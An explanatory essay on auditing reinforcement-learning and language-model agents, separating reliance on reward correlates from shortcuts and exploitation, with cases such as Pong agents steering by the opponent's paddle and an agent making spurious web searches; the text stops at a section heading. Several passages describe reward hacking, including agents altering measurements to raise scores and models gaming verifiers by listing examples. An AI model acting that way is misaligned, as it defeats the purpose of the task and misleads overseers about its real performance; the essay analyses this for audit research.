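# Telling harmful shortcuts apart from legitimately predictive features in agent audits

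## Why reliance on a reward correlate does not show exploitation

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road, or a computer with a web browser and a code interpreter. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Some outcomes bring a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation) to increase total reward over time. A reward correlate is anything in the situation, or any result of an action, that tends to go with high reward. One example is the path of the ball in the arcade game Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

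Agents learn from correlates of reward because training gives them nothing else to learn from. Some correlates carry information that any competent player would use. Others correlate with reward only by an accident of training, or lead to reward by a route that the people who set the task would reject. An audit is meant to determine which kind a trained agent depends on. A feature-level audit examines which inputs or internal variables drive the agent's actions. A trajectory audit reviews the record of what the agent did, what it produced and, where available, the reasoning it wrote along the way. Either kind of audit can find that the agent relies on something that merely correlates with reward, and readers easily mistake that finding for an accusation of cheating.

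Reliance on a reward correlate does not show exploitation, because a correlate can also help with the intended task, as brake lamps do in driving. A driver who brakes because the car ahead brakes is reacting to its red lamps, which correlate with the actual hazard, a car losing speed. New passenger cars in the United States have carried a third brake lamp, high in the centre, since the 1986 model year. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, compared cars with and without it in the crash files of eight states. Because drivers reacted to the lamp, it cut rear-impact crashes by 8.5% in 1987 and by 4.3% in the longer run.

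*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying recordings of a human. Its camera can see a dashboard indicator that comes on whenever the human brakes, and the network learns to brake only when the indicator is on. It matches the recordings closely but drives badly on the road, because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake. An auditor could correctly write that the network "brakes in response to a brake light", but the same description would fit a driver who sensibly brakes when the brake lights of the car ahead come on.

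### Representation, reliance, shortcut, exploitation

Four findings tend to run together in audits, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the agent represents a feature, meaning that the feature can be read from its internal state. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the feature from the network's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that a successful probe may have picked up something correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that later layers of the network may never use what the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports errors in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the internal vectors for the objects, yet replacing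 those vectors no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Whether a probe succeeds or fails, its result alone does not show whether the agent uses the feature.

An agent relies on a feature if it acts differently when the feature changes and all else stays fixed. To show this, the auditor has to intervene by setting the feature to a chosen value instead of watching the values it happens to take. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) likewise concludes that the right way to test what a network uses is to intervene rather than decode.

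Auditors of game-playing agents have often not tested their explanations experimentally. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed papers that used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter to a policy's choices. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested the well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The maps do highlight the area around the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks in the game itself, the highlighted area did not move with the tunnel. Practice may have improved since 2019, but claims based on saliency maps still need this kind of test.

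Changing one feature while holding all else fixed is also hard. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces screens the game could never show, and a policy's response to an impossible screen may mean little. An auditor can edit the game state instead, but teleporting the player to a new position, for example, changes several relevant things at once, and the agent may be reacting to any of them.

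Calling an agent's reliance on a reward correlate a shortcut implies that the correlate stands in for what the designers meant the task to require. That is a claim about the task, so no experiment on the agent can establish it. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that uses the background of photographs to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a spurious cue if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to judge by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious. The network relies on the background in the same way in both cases. A correlation can be spurious for a task even when it holds outside the dataset. Waterbirds are found on water more often, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures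 is an artefact of collection, yet Steinmann and colleagues count both as spurious when the task is about the bird. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, which typically benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which typically benefit from a Python interpreter. They attached a meaningless label, made to look like the reference number of a web index, to the factual questions only. After training, they added the label to maths problems. On one set of problems not used in training, the agent ran a web search 0.9% of the time without the label and 40.1% of the time with it. Because the problems were otherwise identical, the difference shows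 that the agent relied on the label. Yang and colleagues call this reliance spurious only if the search also brings no advantage on the problem. Applying that condition requires a view of what maths problems need, so the change in search rate alone does not establish a shortcut.

Exploitation, the strongest of the four, means that the agent obtains reward through the correlate while failing or bypassing the purpose the reward stands for. The search agent does not meet that description. It got 83.0% of those problems right with the label present and 84.4% without it, so it was making pointless searches but answering about as well as before. Accuracy did fall, from 93.4% to 81.6%, with a different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The agent performed worse with that cue, but it was still not exploiting the reward, because wrong answers earn none. Yang and colleagues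 ran each condition once, on a single model, so small differences in these figures deserve little weight. The pointless searches are not how the agent earns its score, though someone who pays for them may fairly object to the waste.

Suppose a delivery firm pays a bonus to drivers whose vans record few hard stops. One driver leaves longer gaps to the car in front, and another unplugs the sensor. Both actions correlate with the bonus, but only unplugging the sensor exploits it, because that defeats the bonus's purpose. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) makes the same distinction for trained agents, between using more resources than allowed, which can raise real output, and altering the measurement, which raises the score without any such progress. It calls both "shortcuts", meaning any reward-seeking route that bypasses the requirements of the task. Each of its test tasks is designed to have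 an acceptable solution and an unacceptable one that earns more reward, and the reference solution's reward is logged next to an independent check of the work.

Showing exploitation requires that independent check, because legitimate and exploiting agents both earn high reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a general rule from examples. The ordinary scorer accepted any answer that gave the right result on the examples, including one that listed them case by case. A stricter scorer checked the same answers against a structurally equivalent version of the problem, where a general rule still works but a list of the original answers doesn't. The gap between the two scores distinguishes models that found rules from those that only satisfied the ordinary scorer.

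### Why training favours some predictive features

Training does not make agents rely on each feature in proportion to how well it predicts reward, so heavy reliance on a feature does not show that it is informative. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from its input. Earlier work had often mixed the two. A car's third brake lamp raises availability almost without changing predictivity. The same pedal lights it and the side lamps, so it adds almost no new information, but it sits where following drivers tend to look.

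Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two features, a "core" feature that predicted the correct label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was at most equally predictive. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This happened with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, and it also appeared in images where only the size of a coloured shape was changed.

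Their way of measuring the effect matters as much for audits as the effect does:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the statistically optimal classifier

The subtraction is there because the best possible classifier uses both features when they are correlated with each other. A network that relied on the shortcut feature only as much as that classifier does would have a bias of zero. An auditor who treats any reliance on the less predictive feature as a fault would therefore also find fault with the best possible classifier.

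How far the bias is built into networks is less settled. Hermann and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, simple linear networks have no bias towards available features and that networks with a standard nonlinearity do. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that linear networks lean towards shortcut features as well when most of the training examples carry them. The earlier proof took the spread of the data to be very small, and Lim and colleagues let it be larger. In their simplest case the data fall into clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, and the size of the weight that training puts on a cluster's feature is

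weight = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the training examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. With v at zero, π cancels out and a common feature has no edge over a rare one at the same distance. With any real spread, the common feature gets more weight.

These results concern classifiers, but the search experiment suggests that something similar happens in agents that act. Labels that looked like search metadata greatly increased needless searching, while labels that looked like code, attached to the same factual questions, raised it by at most 3.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues tested one cue at several strengths. The habit of needless searching was clear when at least 80% of the training examples with that cue called for search, and largely gone at 70%. During training, accuracy on the factual questions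 rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on the maths stayed flat and no matching habit of needless Python calls appeared. The habit formed only around a tool the agent had learned to use well, so general competence is poor evidence that an agent is free of shortcuts.

### Which correlates researchers object to

Since neither reliance nor even excess reliance on a correlate shows exploitation, an auditor needs a criterion for which correlates an agent may properly use. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined the criteria researchers use in practice. They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept papers with at least one citation and a free PDF, which left 713. From a random sample of 200, they excluded irrelevant and low-quality papers, leaving 49, and added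 16 from the bibliographies of those 49. They each coded all 65 independently, then agreed on a shared codebook. They applied it to the remaining 513 papers, which an assistant helped screen, and included another 222, for a total of 287. They needed no new categories for the added papers.

The codebook has four "frames", each a reason for calling a correlation bad. A paper could fall under several.

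| Reason given | A model should use correlations that... | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition (not one of the four frames) | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

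One of Bell and Wang's examples shows that all the frames can fit a single case. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals, and found that it had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the rate of disease varied by hospital. One can object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that relying on it will fail at a fourth hospital, that no physician would diagnose this way, or that patients may come to harm. These objections all support the same verdict. Audits are harder when such objections conflict, and most of the disagreement about agents is over whether stability under intervention, the conditions of deployment, the designer's intent or harm should then take priority.

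The last row of the table is surprising because statisticians define a spurious correlation as a non-causal one, yet hardly anyone in the sample relied on that definition. One reason is practical, since causes are hard to establish from a fixed dataset. A better reason is that non-causal correlates can be legitimately useful for prediction. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides correlates with how bright the night is, because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. Similarly, pressing the brake pedal both lights a car's brake lamps and slows the car, so a strict rule against non-causal correlates would forbid drivers to use the lamps to tell that the car ahead is slowing.

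The counts show which reasons researchers give in print, but a popular reason can still be a bad one. They also come from a literature with little work on agents, and Bell and Wang expect that such work may produce framings missing from their list.

### Human-likeness as a criterion

Human-likeness is the least used of the four frames, but it has more merit than its 18% share suggests. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. This works on many photographs but fails on a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin, Hermann and colleagues note, looks more like an elephant's. People recognize things reliably across a very wide range of conditions, so departing from how they do it is some evidence that a rule is fragile. An auditor can also foresee more easily where a human-like rule will fail. The test takes little effort, since anyone who drives can see at once what is wrong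 with braking in response to the dashboard light.

Bell and Wang still raise strong objections to the criterion of human-likeness. It assumes a settled account of how people do the task, and there isn't one. Much of psychology rests on participants from Western, educated, rich societies, and some central findings about visual perception differ substantially when researchers repeat the studies elsewhere. Some authors want the internal mechanism to be human-like as well as the behaviour. Chips will never match neurons, so the comparison has to be between cognitive building blocks, and nobody knows well enough which ones people use. Until someone does, almost any function could pass as human-like or be dismissed as spurious.

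The strongest objection to treating reliance on an unfamiliar feature as proof of exploitation is that it would count against some agents for what makes them useful. Developers of diagnostic software often want it to detect what physicians miss, and others want decisions free of known human biases. A system that succeeds at either will sometimes rely on features no person would use. Similarly, an agent that plays Pong by watching the opponent's paddle is not playing as most people would, but that alone does not show whether it is playing badly. An unfamiliar feature is a good reason to run an intervention, but if exploitation is rare among the audited agents, most of those flagged on that basis alone could be false positives.

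## The view that a legitimate feature keeps its link to success under intervention

On the causal view, an agent may properly use a feature if the feature's link to success survives intervention. A driver who brakes when the gap to the car ahead shrinks passes this test, because shortening the gap by any means makes braking the right thing to do. The network that learned to brake when a dashboard indicator came on fails the test, because taping over the indicator stops the network from braking but leaves the road as dangerous as before.

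The strongest argument for this view is that recorded data often cannot separate a good feature from a bad one. In the recordings that the network copied, the indicator predicted braking extremely well. Only a change that breaks the pairing reveals which feature matters. The test's verdicts can also be explained. A feature tied to success by a mechanism should keep that tie when unrelated parts of the world change, but a feature that merely occurred alongside success in training may not. An auditor who knows why the two occurred together can often predict where the agent will fail. Unlike the human-likeness criterion, the causal test does not penalise an agent for using features that no person would use.

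### Testing the agent and testing the task

An auditor can test whether an agent relies on a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the agent's action changes. To test whether the feature is legitimate, the auditor can check whether the same change alters the right action or the outcome. On the causal view, legitimacy depends on the task rather than the agent, so an auditor could in principle establish it before anyone had trained an agent.

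| After the feature changes | The right action changes | The right action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action changes | Legitimate use, if the agent changes in the right direction | Shortcut |
| The agent's action stays the same | The agent misses something it needs | No reliance, and no need for any |

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. An analyst might change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. The test measures the predicted label, but the analyst thinks it should stay the same because of a belief about the true label, that the reviewer liked the food either way.

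An audit that measures only the agent's action cannot distinguish the two cells in the top row, so it produces false positives. For example, if an auditor moves the ball in Pong, a good player's paddle moves too. The audit will flag more such features in a more competent agent, because that agent responds to more of the features that matter.

Testing the task is usually harder because the auditor has to know the right action. In a game with fixed rules, the auditor can often work it out. Yang and colleagues knew that their label had no bearing on maths problems because they had made it meaningless. For a language-model agent on an open-ended task, the auditor may need an expert's judgement or a held-out test, and the verdict can be no more reliable than that judgement or test.

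### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other side misses. The game runs to 21 points and researchers report the margin, so scores range from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents can learn to play the Atari version well while relying mainly on the opponent's paddle to decide where to move.

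They noticed this because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and a decision tree uses the results to pick an action. When the researchers followed the tree's path for one moment in a Pong game, they found that the action depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

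This happened because the game's code moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded both positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They also point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more dependable signal. Ordinary play will therefore rarely reveal that an agent is steering by the paddle.

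They changed the game in two ways to separate the two features. In one version the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other it stops moving after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is as the ball travels towards the agent. On the original game, the readable agents averaged 17.2 and conventional deep networks 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, dropped from 19 and 18 to −15 against the opponent that stops moving.

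Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because for the conventional networks they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays sensibly.

Hiding the opponent tests both the agent and the task. The ball flies as before, so the agent could return it from the same place, but it no longer gets there. On the causal view, the opponent's paddle is therefore a shortcut. However, the agent was not exploiting anything in the original game, because it won points by returning the ball past the opponent, which is what the score is meant to measure.

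Whether a feature is legitimate depends on which decision it informs. The opponent's position does not affect where the agent must be to meet the ball, but it may affect where the agent should send the ball next, since a shot away from the opponent is harder to return. An agent that uses the opponent's position to aim is using it legitimately by the same causal test. An audit that only lists "opponent's paddle" among the agent's inputs cannot show whether the agent uses it to aim or to locate the ball.

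To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the paddle and some other features, such as colours, from the inputs and trained new agents. These agents scored 17.5 on the original game and could also play against the invisible opponent, so they did not need any information from the paddle that they could not get from the ball.

### Recovering a game's causes automatically

To find the Pong shortcut, a person had to read a decision tree and then wonder why the opponent moved as it did. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to automatically discover what causes what in a game. Their program, COMET, records some play, detects the objects in each frame and searches for equations that link each object's properties to cells in the emulator's memory. It then searches for equations that describe how those cells change from one step to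 the next. If an equation includes a new cell, COMET searches for that cell's equation too, and continues until every relevant cell has one. A language model then labels the cells in plain words.

COMET correctly located the ball's horizontal and vertical speed in Pong's memory from a single game of about 8,000 steps with a human player. The researchers checked rules of this kind by overwriting the memory cells. If a cell holds the ball's horizontal speed, setting it to zero should make the ball move straight up and down.

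COMET also picked up the correlation that had misled the agents. It identified the cell holding the ball's vertical speed as the speed of a paddle too. The real rule compares the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, but the two speeds match most of the time, and the equation search favors simple formulas. COMET made a similar error in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Its model of the cars' movement depended on a cell that stays constant until the game ends, but overwriting that cell did not change the cars' speed.

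As one remedy, Dillies and colleagues propose changing the ball's speed and checking whether the rule for the paddle responds directly. The response must be direct because a faster ball soon reaches a new height, and the paddle will follow it there. They had made such interventions by hand and planned to build them into the program. They report no scores for agents that use the extracted models, so their work does not test the hope that such models will keep agents from learning shortcuts. The method also needs access to the environment's internal memory, which an auditor has for an emulated game but not for the open web.

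### Invariance

Pong's rules are simple enough for an auditor to work out the right action. Several formal definitions are meant to extend the causal test to cases where the right action is harder to determine.

One approach compares environments, meaning settings that produce different data for the same task. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, describe the idea behind a family of methods that includes *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). The mapping from the features a model uses to the outcome should be the same in every environment. One way to write this is

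P(outcome | feature, environment 1) = P(outcome | feature, environment 2)

In Pong, the two environments could be matches against the usual opponent and matches against one that stands still. The move needed to meet the ball is the same in both if the ball's position and speed and the agent's own position are the same, but it can differ if only the two paddles' heights are the same. The condition is weaker when the environments are less varied. If every opponent in the data follows the ball, the opponent's paddle position also meets the condition.

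Veitch and colleagues define a condition that applies to single cases and needs no second environment. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z and all else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Applied to an agent, the condition requires the agent to act the same way in two situations that differ only because Z differs. This rules out any reliance on Z, which is reasonable only where the right action does not depend on Z. Veitch and colleagues accept that the analyst has to judge case by case which features belong under Z.

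The definition is hard to check directly because nobody can observe the same customer writing the same review in a worse mood. Veitch and colleagues worked out statistical patterns that any invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Which pattern applies depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In their first example, a program predicts how helpful readers will find a product review, and Z is the review's sentiment. The text causes the label because readers vote after reading it. In their second, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and Z is the film's genre. The label causes the text because reviewers write to explain their rating.

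| How the data arise | Pattern that an invariant predictor must show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) is independent of Z, given the label | Among films with the same rating, predictions do not vary with genre |
| The input causes the label, and Z may share a hidden cause with the label | f(X) is independent of Z | Predictions are spread alike for favourable and unfavourable reviews |
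| The input causes the label, and Z goes with the label only because of how cases entered the dataset | f(X) is independent of Z, given the label | Among equally helpful reviews, predictions do not vary with sentiment |

An auditor who assumes the wrong causal direction will look for the wrong pattern. Veitch and colleagues showed how much this can matter in training. They replaced common words such as "the" in clothing reviews with marked versions, so that the marking agreed with the review's score only 30% of the time. A classifier can exploit this by predicting the opposite of what the marking indicates. During training they penalised classifiers for departing from the pattern implied by one causal direction or the other, then swapped the markings and counted how many predictions flipped. With the penalty that matched the true causal direction, 1.4% flipped. With the other penalty, at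 least 2.8% flipped, and accuracy fell. On a different task with unaltered reviews, where the label again caused the text, the mismatched penalty made classifiers more sensitive to changes in sentiment than they were without it.

Getting the direction right makes a predictor robust to some changes of setting. Under conditions that Veitch and colleagues spell out, the invariant predictor that performs best in training also performs best among invariant predictors wherever the causal relations stay fixed and only the non-causal link between Z and the label varies. Ordinary classifiers lack this protection, and one trained without a penalty did worse than chance when the link between sentiment and helpfulness was reversed in the test data.

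These patterns have limits as audit tools. An invariant predictor must show the pattern, but other predictors can show it too, so a pass proves little. The method also assumes that the part of the input that Z does not influence is statistically independent of Z. Pong violates this assumption badly because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. An agent that follows only the ball will therefore move in step with the opponent's paddle. An auditor who checked recorded games for independence between the two would flag this agent even though it never looks at the opponent's paddle, so auditing a Pong agent requires changing the game.

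Requiring invariance can also rule out useful information. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The extra detail is useful wherever the program runs, but it comes from the customer's sentiment, so a predictor invariant to sentiment must ignore it. Veitch and colleagues proved that, for this reason, the best invariant predictor does not always perform best in the worst case. An auditor who insisted on invariance here would treat the use of good information as a fault.

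### Features that are needed but not sufficient

The difficulty with the detailed review is common in language tasks. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of feature that a model should treat in opposite ways. A good model should ignore a director's name in a film review, because it is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable. The word "not" also correlates with certain labels, but readers need it to understand the text, so a model should use it without relying on it alone.

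To separate such cases, they use two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature x and a label y, averaged over contexts,

probability of necessity = P(the label would no longer be y if x were replaced | x present, label y)

probability of sufficiency = P(the label would become y if x were added | x absent, label not y)

Necessity is how often removing the feature would also remove the label, in cases that have both. Sufficiency is how often adding the feature would also add the label, in cases that have neither. In Wang and Jordan's example of labelling photographs, a dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", but grass in the background isn't, no matter how often dogs stand on it.

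An irrelevant feature scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, while a word such as "not" can score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues call every feature spurious to the extent that it falls short of full sufficiency. They concede that this may make all features in language spurious, since context can alter the effect of any word. The ball's height in Pong is also spurious by this definition. It is necessary for choosing between up and down but not sufficient, because the choice also depends on where the agent's paddle is. A report that an agent relies on a "spurious" feature in this sense is therefore no cause for concern until the auditor has checked the feature's necessity.

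Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing each kind of feature from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The needed feature was the share of words that the two sentences have in common, and the irrelevant one was a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers had added. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on data in which the feature being tested no longer predicted the label. Then they repeatedly found the direction in the model's internal vectors that best encoded that feature and deleted it.

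On the hardest group of examples, which the procedure affected most, word overlap became much harder to read from the vectors after about 300 rounds, and task accuracy fell sharply at the same time. Deleting the exclamation marks left accuracy nearly unchanged. Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that the model has to combine word overlap with other information, such as who did what to whom, so deleting the overlap also destroys the combination. The new Pong agents resemble the exclamation mark case because they had no access to the opponent's paddle and performed no worse without it.

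Their results also count against the common practice of using uneven performance to spot shortcuts. Models trained only on sentence pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in training, because the two groups call for different knowledge. When the feature was exclamation marks, performance was about equal across groups. An agent that does worse when a feature is missing may have seen too few such cases, so the unevenness alone doesn't show that it used the feature as a shortcut.

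### Unrealistic interventions

A critic of the causal view can object that any competent agent will fail if the intervention is strange enough. The Pong agents had never seen a game with an invisible opponent, so their failure may be as uninformative as an agent's response to the blurred screens used in saliency methods.

Joshi and colleagues tested the same models on two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences shared most of their words but neither followed from the other. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% right on pairs from the ordinary test data and 56.2% on HANS, a set which other researchers built to expose reliance on word overlap. BERT-base, a smaller model, got 82.5% and 12.9%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in the training data, such as certain passives and sentences that begin with "probably", and some of the failure that looks like reliance on overlap may come from those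 constructions. An auditor who used only HANS would have judged the problem far worse than one who used only the ordinary data.

One reply is to choose changes that make the task no harder. Blüml and colleagues grant that a drop in score may reflect poor adaptation, so they favour simplified games and check that people still score as well on them. This rules out the explanation that the changed game is harder. It does not quite rule out that the agents are fragile in general, because people adapt better than these agents to almost any change.

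The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the size of the drop in performance. If an agent steers by the opponent's paddle, freezing that paddle near the top of the screen should draw the agent upwards wherever the ball is, whereas general confusion should not push it in any particular direction. *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of Atari games that researchers can modify, includes versions of Pong with a lazy or randomly moving opponent, and others, useful as controls, that change the background colour or hold the score at zero. If a new background hurts an agent as much as a lazy opponent does, the drop is poor evidence that the agent relies on the paddle.

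The Pong finding holds up fairly well against this objection. The lazy opponent puts only familiar objects on the screen. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6 against it, although that agent was already a weaker player. The decision tree also pointed to the paddle before anyone had changed the game. The success of the agents trained without the paddle is weaker evidence than it seems. Hiding the opponent doesn't change their inputs, so their success shows only that the game remains playable.

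### Gauges and alarms

A second objection is that some features are good evidence of an outcome without causing it. A low fuel gauge reading is evidence that a car will soon run out of petrol, but moving the needle to "empty" by hand does not stop the car. On a strict reading of the causal test, a driver who stops for petrol when the gauge is low is using a shortcut, and so is someone who leaves a building because the fire alarm rings. A test that ruled out such features would be useless in an audit, because most of what an agent perceives is an effect of the thing it needs to know about.

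Defenders of the causal view can reply that the auditor has intervened in the wrong place. If the auditor drains the tank instead of turning the needle, the needle falls and stopping for petrol becomes the right thing to do. Veitch and colleagues' definition allows for this. In the film review example, the text is an effect of the rating, and a program may infer the rating from the text as long as the genre does not affect its prediction. Veitch and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues' approach rules out invariant performance in such cases, so an auditor's verdict on a gauge can depend on which formal version of the causal view they apply.

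This reply counts the fuel gauge as a legitimate feature, but it appears to count the opponent's paddle as one too, since moving the ball moves the paddle much as changing the fuel level moves the needle. The agent has less need of the paddle than a driver has of the gauge, because the agent can usually see the ball and the driver can't see into the tank. But the ball flickers, and the paddle may help when the ball is hard to see.

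A better answer considers why the two things in each pair move together. The needle follows the fuel because of a float and wiring, which stay the same when somebody else drives the car, whereas the paddle follows the ball because of how one opponent plays, and another opponent may play differently. Yet wiring can fail, and the opponent in the standard Atari game never changes. If the agent will only ever meet that opponent, the possibility that another would break the link is a poor reason to call the paddle a shortcut. If it will meet others, an auditor should try changing the opponent first. The causal definitions don't settle which of these cases applies, so the auditor also has to know where the agent will be used.

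## The view that deployment conditions decide

On the deployment view, an agent may properly use a correlate that stays informative in the situations the agent will meet in deployment. The correlate need not cause success, so the fuel gauge is acceptable, and so is the brightness of the night as a predictor of the tides.

The case for this view is mostly practical. People usually commission an audit to learn whether an agent will work where they plan to deploy it, and they can't learn that from its behaviour in conditions it will never meet. The view also has wide support, since failure on unseen data was the most common objection in Bell and Wang's sample.

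### A definition from algorithm selection

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka put the view into two conditions in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Their subject is programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. No search program is best on every function, so researchers train a model to look at a sample of a function's values and predict which program will do best. The definition splits the model's input into a core feature and a spurious feature, with y as the quantity to predict:

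in training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

in deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

A spurious feature adds information beyond the core feature during training but none during deployment. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on a spurious feature.

To look for such shortcuts, Tanaka and colleagues randomly stretched and squeezed the values of their test functions without changing their order. Some search programs only compare values, so they behave exactly as before, and the right prediction for them does not change. For a pair of such programs, a model with all the usual features reached an R² of 0.85 on the original functions (1 would be perfect prediction) and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model using only features that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both. A third model, with features computed from the ranks of the values, scored 0.66 on both.

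Which of these models is best depends on the functions the user will give it. Stretching does not change the right answers, so a model's score on a mixture of original and stretched functions is the weighted average of its scores on each kind. The model with all the features beats the rank-based one until about 31% of the functions are stretched, and it beats the 0.45 model until about 65% are. Tanaka and colleagues recommend that models rely only on information the search programs themselves use. This is sensible when nobody knows the mixture, but their definition does not imply it for a user whose functions all resemble the originals. Training on stretched examples, the usual remedy, improved predictions on stretched functions but lowered R² on the original ones by up to 0.31.

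The definition has some gaps when applied to agents. The first condition misses some shortcuts. In Pong, the ball's position and speed already determine where the agent should move, so the opponent's paddle adds almost no information in training. The definition therefore doesn't count the paddle as spurious, yet agents that rely on it fail when the opponent changes. An audit needs to check whether the agent uses such a feature in place of the core one. Under the second condition, a cue that is even slightly informative in deployment does not count as spurious, although it can badly mislead an agent that relies on it as heavily as in training.

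The deployment view is plausible only if y means success at the task. In algorithm selection, y is a program's measured performance, so its meaning isn't in dispute. For an agent, y could be either reward or success, and the choice changes the verdict. The driver who unplugs the sensor in his van keeps earning the bonus as long as the firm pays by sensor, so his trick remains perfectly predictive of reward.

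### When an unreliable cue is worth using

Most cues are neither perfectly reliable in use nor worthless. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks without a certain cue. With the cue it completes 90% while the cue holds and 30% when the cue fails. If the cue fails in a share p of cases, the agent that uses it succeeds at a rate of

0.90 × (1 − p) + 0.30 × p = 0.90 − 0.60p

This is better than 0.80 only if p is below one in six. More generally, using the cue pays if

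p < gain / (gain + loss)

where the gain is what the cue adds when it holds (here 0.10) and the loss is what it takes away when it fails (here 0.50).

The threshold is lower when a failure of the cue does more harm. If the agent completed no tasks when the cue failed, the loss would be 0.80 and the threshold one in nine. The kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. Suppose the agent still completes 30% of tasks when the cue fails, but each extra failure does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, perhaps because the agent deletes files instead of leaving a job unfinished. The loss is then 5.0 and the threshold drops to one in 51, or about 2%.

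The threshold also depends on how well the agent could do without the cue. If better training would raise its performance without the cue from 80% to 88%, the cue adds only 0.02 when it holds and subtracts 0.58 when it fails, so it helps overall only if it fails in fewer than one case in 30. An auditor who measures only reliance has none of these figures, and so cannot distinguish between two agents that rely on a cue equally but deserve opposite verdicts.

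To estimate p, an auditor needs data from the deployment environment, not the training environment. If the cue holds in each of 17 independent cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in six. For the threshold of one in 51, the auditor needs 152 independent cases without a failure to have the same confidence.

### Unstable features that help, and some that do nothing

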